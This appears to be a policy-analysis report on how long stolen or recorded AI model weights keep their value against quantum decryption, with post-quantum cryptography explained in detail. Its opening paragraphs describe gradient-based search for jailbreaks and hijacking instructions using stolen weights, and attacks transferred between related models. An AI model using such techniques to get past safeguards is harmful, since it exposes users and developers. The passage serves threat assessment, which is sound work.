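An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input alters the model's output. This makes it easier to find wording that gets past the model's safeguards, or hidden instructions that take control of the model while it handles someone's email. Attackers can also look for such weaknesses without the weights. CAISI used an automated system that tried one candidate attack after another on each model. But with a closed model, every attempt goes through the developer's servers, where someone may notice it.

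An attack on one model sometimes works on another, particularly if the two are closely related. Developers often make several versions from the same base model and reuse training data and methods in the next generation. An adversary could therefore practise on a stolen copy and then attack the version that a rival's government or companies use.

This advantage probably fades over one to three years, as the developer replaces the base model and trains newer versions to resist known attacks. It could last longer where an old model stays in service, for example in industrial equipment or a government system that takes years to approve each update.

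### What would make stolen weights last longer

If developers agreed to stop or slow the training of more capable models, weights recorded just before the agreement would stay near the frontier for longer. A state that had promised not to train such a model might also be more tempted to steal one.

A slowdown would preserve the value of stolen weights only if it also restricted open-weight models. If only the leading closed developers slowed down, open-weight developers would catch up sooner, and the stolen model would lose its value faster. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 scored about 9 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 in May 2025. If the frontier stood still, open models improving at that pace would close an 8-point gap in about nine months.

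**An end to strong open releases.** Some developers appear to be retreating from open weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Meta has moved from open to closed models. Moonshot and the Chinese company Alibaba have tightened licences for their largest models, and developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, has said that open models often lack a clear way to pay for themselves.

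In July 2026 the White House suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions, @IT reports. China has required registration for the export of some AI technologies since 16 October, and Inc. Russia says the rule covers open-weight models.

So far this has not stopped the releases. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, weeks after the Chinese rule took effect. According to @IT, 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models, and China supports several of its open-weight developers through a state fund of about $8 billion. A stricter licence wouldn't deter someone who is willing to steal a model. Developers also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the existing open models would still limit what a thief gains from older stolen ones.

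If strong releases did end, a newly stolen model would keep its value for longer, depending on how soon the adversary could train something similar. By the halving rule above, the computing power needed for that falls to an eighth in two years, which suggests that the stolen model would stay valuable to a well-funded state for a few years.

AI systems that speed up AI research could let one developer keep widening its lead over all the others. Open-weight developers might then take years instead of months to match a given model. A thief who got a copy early could also use it for AI research and build a better model.

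But faster progress would also leave the stolen copy further behind the leader. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods and larger training runs together already increase effective computing power more than tenfold each year. At that rate, a two-year-old model would have been trained with less than a hundredth of the effective computing power used for the newest one. An adversary trying to overtake the leader would gain little from a model that old, but one who wanted a specific ability that nobody offered openly might still gain a lot.

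Mozilla's figures don't yet show such a lead. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's calculation that the length of task models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. This is only weak reassurance, because a lead that began with a developer's internal models might not show up in public data until later.

The lifetimes in the table run from the date of the recording, and they assume that strong open releases continue.

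| What the thief gains | Evidence | Plausible lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a leading general model | Measured open-weight lag, mostly 4–8 months in 2026 | Under a year for a released model; one to two years for an unreleased one (judgement) |
| Saved training cost | Same lag; computing cost halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 | Under a year if an open equal appears; otherwise a few years (judgement) |
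| Hacking ability without safeguards | Measured lag of 4–7 months, but uncertain after the jump of April 2026 | One to two years (judgement) |
| Dangerous biological ability without safeguards | Depends on what open-weight developers leave out | One year to more than ten (judgement) |
| Specialised ability | Depends on who else can obtain the data | Two to ten years (judgement) |
| Clues to design and training | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest weeks to years, without measurements | Up to about five years (judgement) |
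| Memorised private data | Depends on how long the data stays sensitive | Days for a changed password; decades for medical records (judgement) |
| Help in attacking later models | Depends on how much successors share with the stolen model | One to three years, longer where old models stay in service (judgement) |

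## Why is the threat horizon for weights different from that for state secrets?

Governments mean to keep some secrets for 25, 50 or 75 years, while a frontier model loses most of its value to a thief within two. If a CRQC arrived in 2040, its owner could still use today's recordings to identify a living spy, but a general-purpose model recorded today would have been out of date for more than a decade. However, a few things contained in weights keep their value, and weights may travel over the same cable as data that stays sensitive for much longer.

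### How long state secrets are meant to last

President Obama set the American classification rules in 2009, in *Executive Order 13526*, published by the Information Security Oversight Office. Federal regulations still rest on that order, as eCFR, the government's online edition, shows. An official who classifies a document has to choose a date or an event that will end its secrecy. The usual limits are:

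- 10 years, if the official can't settle on an earlier date
- up to 25 years, if the official decides that the information is sensitive enough
- up to 50 years, if an agency obtains an exemption on one of nine grounds, such as harm to American codes or to relations with another country
- up to 75 years for information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction

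An interagency panel must approve any classification beyond 75 years, and the order prohibits indefinite classification. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* adds that agencies must define each exemption narrowly and give it an end date.

The state secrets that stay sensitive longest are the identities of spies and the designs of nuclear weapons. Someone who starts spying at 30 may still be alive 50 years later, with children in the country they betrayed. A workable nuclear weapon design still works after 50 years because the physics hasn't changed.

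Other secrets expire quickly. A message giving the time and place of a raid loses most of its value once the raid is over, although it may still show how the force plans its raids. The order therefore lets an official tie declassification to an event. It also exempts formal war plans from release at 25 years only while they remain in effect, or where active plans reuse parts of them.

These periods show how far ahead a government has to think, but officials set them in advance, so they don't measure how much harm a leak would do in year 24. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) gives diplomatic, intelligence, health and genomic records lifetimes of decades. To find the date by which data needs protection, it subtracts the data's lifetime from the date a CRQC arrives. If one arrives in 2040, a 25-year secret needed quantum-safe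 encryption from 2015, while a model that is valuable for two years needs it from 2038.

### Venona: telegrams recorded in wartime and read for decades

American codebreakers have benefited from old recordings before. The US Army began collecting encrypted Soviet telegrams in 1939 but didn't study them until February 1943, in a project later codenamed Venona, according to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019).

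A Soviet clerk replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a one-time pad. The system should have been unbreakable as long as the sender and receiver used each page of the pad only once, but the Soviet manufacturer apparently reused some pages. The codebreakers exploited messages that shared the same random numbers.

Progress was slow. In July 1946 the analyst Meredith Gardner extracted a phrase from a message that Soviet intelligence had sent from New York in August 1944. That December he read a two-year-old telegram listing leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. Between 1947 and 1952 the codebreakers solved most of the readable messages from 1944 and 1945. Messages from 1942 and 1943 used an older codebook, which they could not break until 1953. The project ran until October 1980, partly because investigators still hoped to identify the people behind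 the cover names.

Those names kept the telegrams valuable. Wartime messages led the FBI to the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs in 1949 and to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1950. In December 1946, Gardner also decrypted a message about the 1944 presidential campaign, which was probably of little use to anyone by then. Like a file of model weights, the archive held secrets that stayed useful for very different lengths of time.

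The Soviets learned early that the Americans were studying their messages. One Soviet agent worked at the codebreakers' headquarters, and another, the British official Kim Philby, regularly received summaries of the translations. But the Soviets couldn't get the messages back, according to the National Security Agency's history. A developer who discovered a tap on its cable would likewise be unable to get back what had already been recorded.

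"Harvest now, decrypt later" (HNDL) differs from Venona because Shor's algorithm doesn't require the sender to make a mistake. The Venona codebreakers depended on a manufacturing error, so they could read 49% of the New York station's 1944 messages to Moscow but only 1.8% of those from 1942.

The United States did not publicly release any translations until July 1995, more than 50 years after the work began, according to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996). A state with a working CRQC would have the same reason to keep its success secret, so developers may not learn when recorded transfers become readable.

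### A model that prices each year of delay

Mosca's inequality gives only a yes or no. Animesh Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, estimates how many dollars an organisation puts at risk with each further year of delay. Shaw calculates this separately for ordinary theft and for HNDL, so that an organisation can rank both on one list. The model has six inputs:

- V, the loss in dollars if the data leaks
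- λ, the yearly rate of ordinary theft
- L, the number of years the data stays sensitive
- h, the share of the traffic that an adversary can record
- τ, the value of the new data each year, divided by V
- ρ, a discount rate, which gives later losses less weight

Leaving ordinary theft unaddressed costs λ × V per year, and leaving the key exchange unchanged costs τ × V × h × I per year. Without discounting, I is the probability that a CRQC arrives while the data is still sensitive and before an ordinary thief has taken it. The second condition avoids counting the same loss twice. Shaw sets the quantum cost to zero if the key exchange is already quantum-safe.

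To find I, the model needs the probability F(t) that a CRQC exists within t years. Shaw uses a Weibull curve, a standard formula for waiting times:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^β)

Here α is the number of years until the probability reaches 63%. If β is greater than 1, the chance of arrival in any given year rises over time. Shaw fits the curve to the 10-year and 15-year estimates in the 2025 expert survey. The upper ends of the experts' ranges give an early curve, with α = 13.18, β = 1.433 and an even chance of arrival within 10.2 years. The lower ends give a late curve, with α = 17.90, β = 1.912 and an even chance within 14.8 years.

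Shaw tried the model on the designs of four public software systems.

| System | Median lifetime of its data | Assets whose quantum cost exceeds their ordinary cost | Pairs of assets that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSIP, a national identity platform | 50 years | 4 of 9 | 5 of 36 |
| OpenMRS, a medical-record system | 20 years | 1 of 10 | 6 of 45 |
| Apache Fineract, a banking platform | 10 years | 1 of 9 | 0 of 36 |
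| Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop | 4 years | 0 of 7 | 2 of 21 |

The largest effect was on MOSIP's registration packets, which enrolment centres send over a network. Shaw assumed that the packets use RSA to wrap their keys and must stay secret for 50 years. Delaying cost $800,700 a year from the quantum threat and $10,000 from ordinary theft, which moved the packets from sixth place on the list to first. In the banking system, off-site backups had a quantum cost of $232,300 and an ordinary cost of $100,000, but the ranking of assets did not change.

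Shaw also compared these changes with the disagreement expected between two analysts estimating the inputs separately. For MOSIP, the changes were 1.36 times as large as that disagreement. For the other three systems, the expected disagreement changed the list more than the quantum threat did.

The results are only illustrative because Shaw, an independent researcher, assumed the inputs from public documentation, with help from a language model, and has no data on actual losses to test the scores against. The recordable share h and the turnover τ have the weakest support. An earlier draft overstated the possible loss for two MOSIP assets about tenfold. After the correction, the registration packets still ranked first, but only at low discount rates. The dollar figures therefore deserve little trust, but the formulas are useful for model weights because they show which assumptions most affect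 the result.

### What the arrival curve implies for weights

Suppose that weights recorded today keep their full value for two years and then become worthless. The chance that a CRQC arrives within those two years is 1.5% on the late curve and 6.5% on the early one. For a state secret with a 25-year lifetime, the chances are 85% and 92%. The secret is 14 to 57 times as likely as the weights to be readable while it still matters.

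Shaw found that uncertainty about when a quantum computer will arrive explained at most 17% of the uncertainty in the quantum cost of the assets he examined most closely. That finding doesn't carry over to weights. The two arrival curves differ by seven percentage points at 25 years, because a quantum computer is likely by then under both, but at two years one curve is more than four times as high as the other.

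A sudden drop to zero after two years is unrealistic, so it makes sense to let the value decline steadily. If it halves every six months, the share left after T years is 2^(−2T). This is a faster decline than the halving of training costs every eight months, but in line with how quickly open-weight models catch up. Weights worth $100 million when the adversary records them would then be worth:

- $25 million after one year
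- $6.3 million after two years
- $1.6 million after three years
- $95 after ten years

Averaged over all possible arrival dates, the expected share of the value left when a CRQC appears is 0.4% on the late curve and 1.9% on the early one, or $0.4–1.9 million of the original $100 million. If the value halved once a year instead, the share would be 1.4–4.9%.

These averages do not represent a typical outcome. More than 90% of the $0.4–1.9 million comes from the 3–11% chance, according to the curves, that a machine appears within three years. If the wait is longer, which is more likely, the adversary gets almost nothing. The estimate also depends on the part of the curve that is least certain for this purpose, because Shaw fitted it to survey answers about 10 and 15 years, not two or three.

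#### A machine in 2029

The case where a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) arrives early should be calculated separately. Google has set 2029 as the target for its own migration, and its policy analyst Eugenia Lostri told congressional staff in November 2026 that the timeline to a CRQC is shrinking, MeriTalk reports. The target shows that a leading builder of quantum computers doesn't want to rely on a later date, though it isn't a forecast of when a CRQC will arrive.

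If an adversary recorded a general-purpose model's weights at the end of 2026 and a CRQC appeared during 2029, the weights would retain between 1.6% and 6.3% of their value. The thief would therefore gain little even if a CRQC were certain to appear that year.

Weights recorded shortly before a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) arrives would still have some value. If weights lose half their value every six months, those recorded six months before would keep half. Suppose a developer sends an equally valuable new model every six months, the last of them six months before the CRQC arrives. The adversary's recordings would then be worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds the value of one new model, however many years the recording has gone on. An archive of state secrets that stay sensitive for 25 years would hold 25 years of material that still mattered.

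Weights and state secrets therefore need different deadlines for switching to a post-quantum key exchange. If the developer switched soon after the transfer made two years before a code-breaking quantum computer arrived, the recorded archive would be worth only about an eighth of a new model. A foreign ministry that switched at the same time would have exposed more than two decades of cables. The developer's advantage is smaller in practice because nobody knows when the computer will arrive, and the state that builds it may keep it secret, so no developer can plan to switch two years beforehand.

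#### The parts that last

Some contents of the file, such as memorised medical details or dangerous biological knowledge, lose value much more slowly. If they stay sensitive for ten years, the chance that a CRQC arrives within that period is 28–49%, which is the survey's ten-year range.

If these contents made up only 1–4% of the file's starting value, they would contribute as much to the expected loss as the rest of the file. A developer deciding how urgently to protect a transfer should therefore consider what data the model was trained on as well as how capable it is.

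### When ordinary theft is the larger danger

Shaw's model also gives a way to compare HNDL with hacked servers and dishonest employees. The quantum cost exceeds the ordinary cost when τ × h × I is greater than λ. The value V cancels out, so the comparison is the same for a $10 million AI model as for a $10 billion one.

If a developer sends two new models a year, each worth as much as the current one, τ is 2. If an adversary can record half the traffic, h is 0.5. Their product is 1, so the quantum cost can be larger only if the rate of ordinary theft is below F(L), the chance that a CRQC arrives within the data's lifetime.

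This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the longer the data stays valuable, the more time an ordinary thief has to steal it first. The last column of the table accounts for this by giving the rate of ordinary theft below which the quantum threat causes the greater loss, with no discounting.

| How the data keeps its value | Chance that a CRQC arrives in time | Quantum threat costs more if ordinary theft is below |
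|---|---|---|
| Halves every six months | No fixed end; 0.4–1.9% of the value left on average | 0.4–1.9% a year |
| Full value for 2 years | 1.5–6.5% | 1.5–6.0% a year |
| Full value for 10 years | 28–49% | 13–20% a year |
| Full value for 25 years | 85–92% | 16–21% a year |

Nobody knows the yearly rate of theft for frontier weights. Shaw's scale runs from 1% to 100% a year. Its main empirical support is a 2018 study of companies that had already suffered a data breach. Their estimated chance of another breach within two years was 27.9%, or about 16% a year. That figure covers breaches of any kind, so the rate for weights is probably lower.

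If ordinary theft occurs at a rate of 5% a year, it would cost 3 to 13 times as much as "harvest now, decrypt later" (HNDL) attacks for weights that halve in value every six months. For contents that stay sensitive for ten years, HNDL attacks would cost more than ordinary theft.

Half is also a high estimate of the share of traffic an adversary could record. If a developer's private fibre and link encryption reduced that share to 5%, the first threshold would fall to between 0.04% and 0.2% a year. Because storage is so cheap, h depends almost entirely on access to the line.

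Shaw treats the ordinary thief and the owner of the quantum computer as independent, but admits that this assumption fails for a state that is both. Any state able to build a CRQC is probably also among the most capable hackers. If it has already copied the model from a server, decrypting a recording of the transfer gains it nothing. The table therefore probably overstates the risk from quantum decryption.

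### Is protecting weights from HNDL urgent?

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, treats weights as long-lived assets that need protection urgently. This position has merit because a developer can't undo a recording. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity adviser at the law firm Venable, made the same point about government data at the November briefing. He said that policymakers often pay for security after an incident, and "If we do that in this case, we lose."

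The argument works only if the data is still valuable when a CRQC arrives. It fits general-purpose models poorly, because measurements put open-weight models only about four to eight months behind the frontier. It fits specialised models much better, along with any model whose memorised data or dangerous abilities would still matter in ten years. It would also fit general-purpose models if AI progress stopped.

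For a released general-purpose model with no sensitive training data, the calculations above mostly support the opposite view, that weights expire too soon to matter. Security Boulevard's *Can Your AI Infrastructure Withstand Quantum Decryption* (2026) recommends sorting AI assets by shelf life and gives a lower priority to a model that will be obsolete in three months. This is a marketing article and offers no evidence for the three months, which is shorter than most measured lags. An obsolete model can also still be dangerous, because a thief may want it for something its successors refuse to do.

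A third argument for migrating to post-quantum cryptography does not depend on how long weights stay valuable. Migration costs little compared with the value of the data a developer sends, and the links that carry weights also carry data that stays sensitive for much longer. Developers may copy users' conversations, research documents and private training data between sites for backup or analysis. Some users ask a chatbot about an illness, a divorce or a crime, and those conversations can remain damaging for the rest of the users' lives.

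Suppose a link carries weights worth $100 million and user data whose disclosure would cost $5 million at any time in the next 25 years. The expected loss from decryption by a quantum computer is $0.4–1.9 million for the weights and $4.2–4.6 million for the user data, although the data is worth only a twentieth as much.

Recording a backup link also suits an adversary with little time on a quantum computer. If a typical conversation takes up 5 KB, 400 million of them fit in 2 TB, the size of the weight file in the earlier examples. If a developer copies them to another site over one TLS 1.3 connection, the adversary has to break only one key exchange to read them all. Recording the same conversations as they passed between users and the service could mean breaking millions of key exchanges.

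Both premises of this argument need checking for each developer. Weights may have a dedicated link, in which case a new key exchange on that link doesn't protect user data elsewhere. Migration isn't always cheap either. Schwartz warned that it could be costly for agencies with older hardware, and Vincent Voci of the network company Cloudflare told the same briefing that some old industrial equipment can't support the upgrade at all. A frontier developer's data centres are mostly new, so it should have fewer such problems, but a single old encryption device at one end of a cable can delay the upgrade of the whole link.

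The third argument is the most convincing, partly because it holds even if the estimated lifetime of weights is wrong. It does change the order of upgrades. A developer that can't upgrade everything at once should usually start with the links that carry user data and confidential research, and give a dedicated weight link the same priority only if its models are unreleased, specialised or trained on private records.

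### Does AI progress speed up both clocks?

Faster AI progress makes a recorded model obsolete sooner, but it may also hasten the arrival of a quantum computer that could decrypt the recording. The clearest example is the design for a codebreaking machine with about 10,000 atoms. In an interview recounted by the software company MindStudio, the physicist John Preskill, one of the researchers, said he was surprised by how far the number of qubits had fallen. Much of the reduction came from OpenEvolve, a program that uses language models to propose and improve algorithms. The team's early algorithms were about 1,000 times worse, and one author said the project "would not work" without the AI-assisted improvements.

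In *How AI just dramatically sped up the quantum risk for Bitcoin*, Fenton (2026) likewise calls AI the key to that result, and Caltech warns in its announcement of the study that digital communications could be vulnerable sooner than expected. These accounts come from a company blog, a cryptocurrency magazine and the researchers' own university, so they may exaggerate. They also cover only the design of a machine, which is easier than building one.

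If AI did speed up both processes equally, the two effects would cancel for the general value of weights. The expected share left at arrival depends only on the ratio between how fast the value halves and how soon the machine comes. The figures are:

- 0.4–1.9% if neither changes, or if both become twice as fast
- 1.4–4.9% if only the quantum computer arrives twice as fast
- 0.1–0.7% if only the weights lose value twice as fast

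Data about people, such as medical histories, doesn't expire sooner when AI improves, so nothing offsets the added risk from an earlier CRQC. If the wait for a CRQC were halved, the chance that it arrives within ten years would rise from 28–49% to 71–84%. Rapid AI progress therefore strengthens the case for protecting user data but leaves the case for protecting weights roughly unchanged.

AI might also shorten the wait by finding an attack that needs no quantum computer. Palo Alto Networks' *The AI-Quantum Convergence* argues that if AI can find mathematical shortcuts in current algorithms, recorded data will become readable much sooner than 2029. The company sells security products, and no public result breaks the elliptic-curve key exchange that protects most transfers. But such a discovery would be worse for weights than anything in Shaw's curves, because if it came within a year, a model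 recorded today would still have at least a quarter of its value.

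## What do the NIST post-quantum standards provide, and how far can they be trusted?

ML-KEM is NIST's replacement for the key exchanges that a quantum computer could break. If a link uses ML-KEM, Shor's algorithm can't decrypt a recording of its traffic. But ML-KEM is much newer than the methods it replaces, and in 2026 AI models began to find new attacks on related systems.

### What each standard is for

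In August 2024 NIST published three standards, the outcome of a public competition that it opened in 2016:

- ML-KEM (FIPS 203) lets two machines establish a shared key.
- ML-DSA (FIPS 204) produces digital signatures for general use.
- SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) also produces signatures. Its security depends only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand well, but its signatures are longer.

Of the NIST standards, only ML-KEM protects recorded traffic from being decrypted later, because forging a signature doesn't help anyone decrypt a recording. The signature standards protect against an attacker who already has a quantum computer able to break today's signatures and uses it to impersonate a server or forge a software update. Cloudflare's *NIST's pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) therefore treats key agreement as the more urgent problem, and Regenscheid gives agencies the same advice.

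NIST is preparing two more standards. FIPS 206 will cover Falcon, a lattice method with shorter signatures than ML-DSA. The other will cover HQC, which NIST selected in March 2025 as a second method for establishing keys. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, so a discovery that broke ML-KEM would not necessarily break HQC. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a list of publications last updated in August 2026, included neither standard, even as a draft.

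### Learning with errors, in small numbers

ML-KEM's security depends on a problem called learning with errors. The small example below illustrates the problem using arithmetic modulo 97, which means dividing each result by 97 and keeping the remainder.

Site A's secret is the pair (3, 5). To make a public key, it picks pairs of random numbers, combines each pair with the secret and adds a small error:

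- For 10 and 20, it computes 3 × 10 + 5 × 20 = 130, which leaves 33. It adds an error of 1 and publishes (10, 20; 34).
- For 45 and 7, it computes 3 × 45 + 5 × 7 = 170, which leaves 73. It adds an error of 1 and publishes (45, 7; 74).

Without the errors, an eavesdropper could find the secret by solving two equations in two unknowns with school algebra. The errors make the same algebra give (23, 29), which fits both published rows exactly but is not the secret.

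To send one encrypted bit, Site B now adds the two rows and gets (55, 27; 11). The last number is 11 because 34 + 74 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 97. To send a 0, Site B would send this result unchanged. To send a 1, it adds 48, about half of 97, to the last number and sends (55, 27; 59).

Site A uses its secret to compute 3 × 55 + 5 × 27 = 300, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 97, and subtracts that from 59 to get 50. The two errors make the result 2 more than 48, but it is still much nearer to 48 than to 0, so the bit is 1. If site B had sent a 0, the result would have been 2. The method works as long as the errors add up to less than about 24, a quarter of the modulus.

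Anyone could break this toy version by trying all 9,409 possible secrets. In ML-KEM-768, the middle of the standard's three versions, the secret consists of 768 small numbers and the modulus is 3,329. Solving that many equations by algebra multiplies the errors until they hide the answer. The best attacks known instead treat the rows as a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and look for unusually short distances between points. The work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

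A random table of 768 rows and 768 columns would contain 589,824 independent numbers. ML-KEM instead divides its table into nine blocks and generates each block from a single row of 256 numbers, by shifting the row and changing some signs. Only 2,304 of the numbers are independent. This makes the keys smaller and the arithmetic faster, but it gives an attacker a pattern they could try to exploit. Cryptographers call lattices with such a pattern structured. FrodoKEM, a related but slower scheme, uses unstructured lattices.

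### How ML-KEM sets up a key

Suppose site A opens a connection to site B.

1. **Key generation.** Site A generates a random 32-byte seed and expands it into the public table. It generates a secret and a set of small errors, multiplies the table by the secret and adds the errors. It sends the result to site B together with the seed. These two items are the public key.
2. **Encapsulation.** Site B generates a random 32-byte number, m. It hashes m with a digest of the public key, which gives the shared key and the random values it needs for encryption. It then encrypts the 256 bits of m much as in the example, adding 1,665 for each 1. Instead of adding up chosen rows, it combines all of them using small random multipliers and adds fresh errors. It sends the resulting ciphertext to site A.
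3. **Decapsulation.** Site A uses its secret to recover 256 noisy values and rounds each one to 0 or 1,665, which gives m. It hashes m in the same way and gets the same shared key.

Site A then encrypts m again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If the two differ, it continues with a random-looking key that is useless to the sender. Without this check, an attacker could send slightly altered ciphertexts, watch which ones failed and gradually work out the secret. The errors can also make an honest exchange fail, but in ML-KEM-768 the chance is less than one in 10⁴⁹.

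In Diffie–Hellman, each side can prepare its public value without waiting for the other, but with ML-KEM, site B can't produce its message until it has site A's public key. TLS 1.3 already works in that order, but other protocols may not. IETF's *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* warns that some protocols may need to be significantly redesigned for the switch.

ML-KEM messages are much larger than elliptic-curve ones. The table compares its two larger versions with X25519, the usual key exchange on Curve25519.

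| | X25519 | ML-KEM-768 | ML-KEM-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key, site A to site B | 32 bytes | 1,184 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| Reply, site B to site A | 32 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| Total | 64 bytes | 2,272 bytes | 3,136 bytes |
| Shared key | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Intended to be as hard to break as | Nothing, against a CRQC | AES-192 | AES-256 |

Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, call the extra communication the one major drawback of lattices, since fitting these messages into web connections takes considerable engineering. In a 2 TB weight transfer, however, using ML-KEM-1024 instead of ML-KEM-768 adds only 864 bytes, so there is little reason to choose the smaller version if the equipment supports both. The NSA requires ML-KEM-1024 for national security systems at every classification level, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS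 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

### What a hybrid key exchange adds

The hybrid that web browsers use most is X25519MLKEM768. The browser and server run X25519 and ML-KEM-768 in the same handshake, and the two key exchanges take 2,336 bytes in total. Each produces a 32-byte shared secret. The two machines join the secrets and derive the session keys from all 64 bytes with the usual TLS hash chain, so someone who knows only one secret can't compute the keys.

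New cryptographic methods are sometimes broken suddenly, which is the reason to combine them with an established one. SIKE, another method for establishing keys, had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real connections, but only in a hybrid with the established method X25519, so the break did not expose that traffic.

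Once a CRQC exists, however, the classical half protects nothing, and a recorded session is only as safe as ML-KEM. How much the hybrid helps therefore depends on how long the data must stay secret. If someone found a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer in 2030 and a CRQC arrived in 2040, X25519 would protect a recorded hybrid session for those ten years. Most weights would be worthless by then, but a user's medical questions would still need to be kept secret.

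Governments disagree about whether hybrids should be permanent. *PQC Dialogue with Government Stakeholders*, a record of a meeting held before the spring of 2025, notes that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security recommends combining lattice methods with others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre eventually wants post-quantum methods alone, but accepts hybrids where they speed up migration. Using one method keeps the software simpler, and the classical half of a hybrid will eventually be useless. But on a link that carries model weights, the classical half adds 64 bytes and offers protection during the years when the weights matter most, so the German position fits better.

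The classical half may be weaker than it looked. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* carries a Wall Street Journal report in which a US official said the American agencies' December 2026 warning concerned a discovery other than Anthropic's lattice research. Within two days, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that its browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, one of the two curves common in TLS, and urged websites to adopt X25519MLKEM768.

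Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from P-256. It had no inside information, but said it understood that someone had made a substantial advance, using ordinary computers, against at least one system, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told Reuters that nothing in the browser makers' moves indicates a practical break. Nobody has said publicly whether the discovery affects P-256 or would extend to Curve25519. If it did lead to an attack on the elliptic-curve key exchange, only ML-KEM would keep recorded hybrid traffic secret.

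### HAWK and AES: the results of July 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found two new attacks. One was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature method that had reached the third round of a separate NIST competition. The other was on a shortened version of AES.

HAWK's security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. The Hacker News explains that Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown how a suitable symmetry would reduce the problem to a search in a lattice half the size. They did not know of a symmetry that would work on HAWK, but Anthropic's Mythos model found one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes how one of the model's agents tried to dismiss the idea before a second agent worked out how to use it.

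The attack had very different consequences for different key sizes:

- For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target, the work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps. Anthropic's program is expected to recover a key in three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.
- For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ elementary operations. A computer doing a billion billion of these a second would still need about ten million years.
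- For HAWK-1024, it fell from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸².

The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the public announcement, but Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, as the newsletter qtonicquantum points out. ML-KEM does not use HAWK's lattice problem, and Anthropic said the attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general.

The AES attack covers seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128. Cryptanalysts study shortened ciphers to measure the remaining safety margin. Earlier attacks on seven rounds had to try 256 possible values at one stage. The model found a quantity that stays the same for all of them, so the attacker can skip that stage. Anthropic estimates that this makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster. It tested the parts of the attack separately and ran the whole method only on a much smaller cipher.

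This attack doesn't help someone holding a recorded checkpoint. The attacker would have to choose about 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of data and get the developer to encrypt all of them under one key. A 2 TB file contains about 2³⁷ blocks, none of which the attacker chose. The attack also works on only seven of AES-128's ten rounds, and AES-256 has 14 rounds.

The time and money needed to find these attacks may matter more than the attacks themselves. HAWK had been open to public scrutiny for years and had passed two rounds of expert review. According to The Hacker News, the model developed the HAWK attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialise in lattices. The AES run cost about the same, but two people then spent nearly a month checking the result.

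If serious attempts at cryptanalysis now cost so little, people will make many more of them against ML-KEM. Each public failure to break it would justify more confidence, but a state that broke it in private would have strong reasons to keep that secret.

AI can also find mistakes in the software that implements these methods. Anthropic says its model had earlier found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. Some of these mistakes help someone with a recording more than others. If a program's running time depends on its secret key, an attacker has to measure the program while it runs. But if a faulty random number generator produced predictable secrets, an attacker could guess them years later from the recording alone, without a quantum computer or any progress in mathematics.

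### The lattice attack of November 2026

Several claims that lattice cryptography had been broken came before Anthropic's. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors, but withdrew the claim within days after two readers found an error in the ninth step (Schneier 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*).

Two more claims failed in 2026. A paper posted in the spring presented a supposed break of ML-KEM, but experts quoted in *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) showed that the quantity it attacked did not depend on the secret key. On 31 July Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, circulated a draft that, if correct, would have threatened lattice cryptography as a whole. About two weeks later Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that his argument could not produce an efficient attack, according to the security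 company Keyfactor.

Other attacks on structured lattices have held up. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, gives the example of a well-known encryption system that Craig Gentry introduced in 2009. That system is vulnerable to an efficient quantum attack when it uses the same kind of polynomial structure as ML-KEM. ML-KEM's defenders reply that it combines several structured blocks, and that the attack works only on a single block. Bernstein regards this reply as the latest in a series of retreats. He has a stake in the argument because he helped design rival post-quantum methods.

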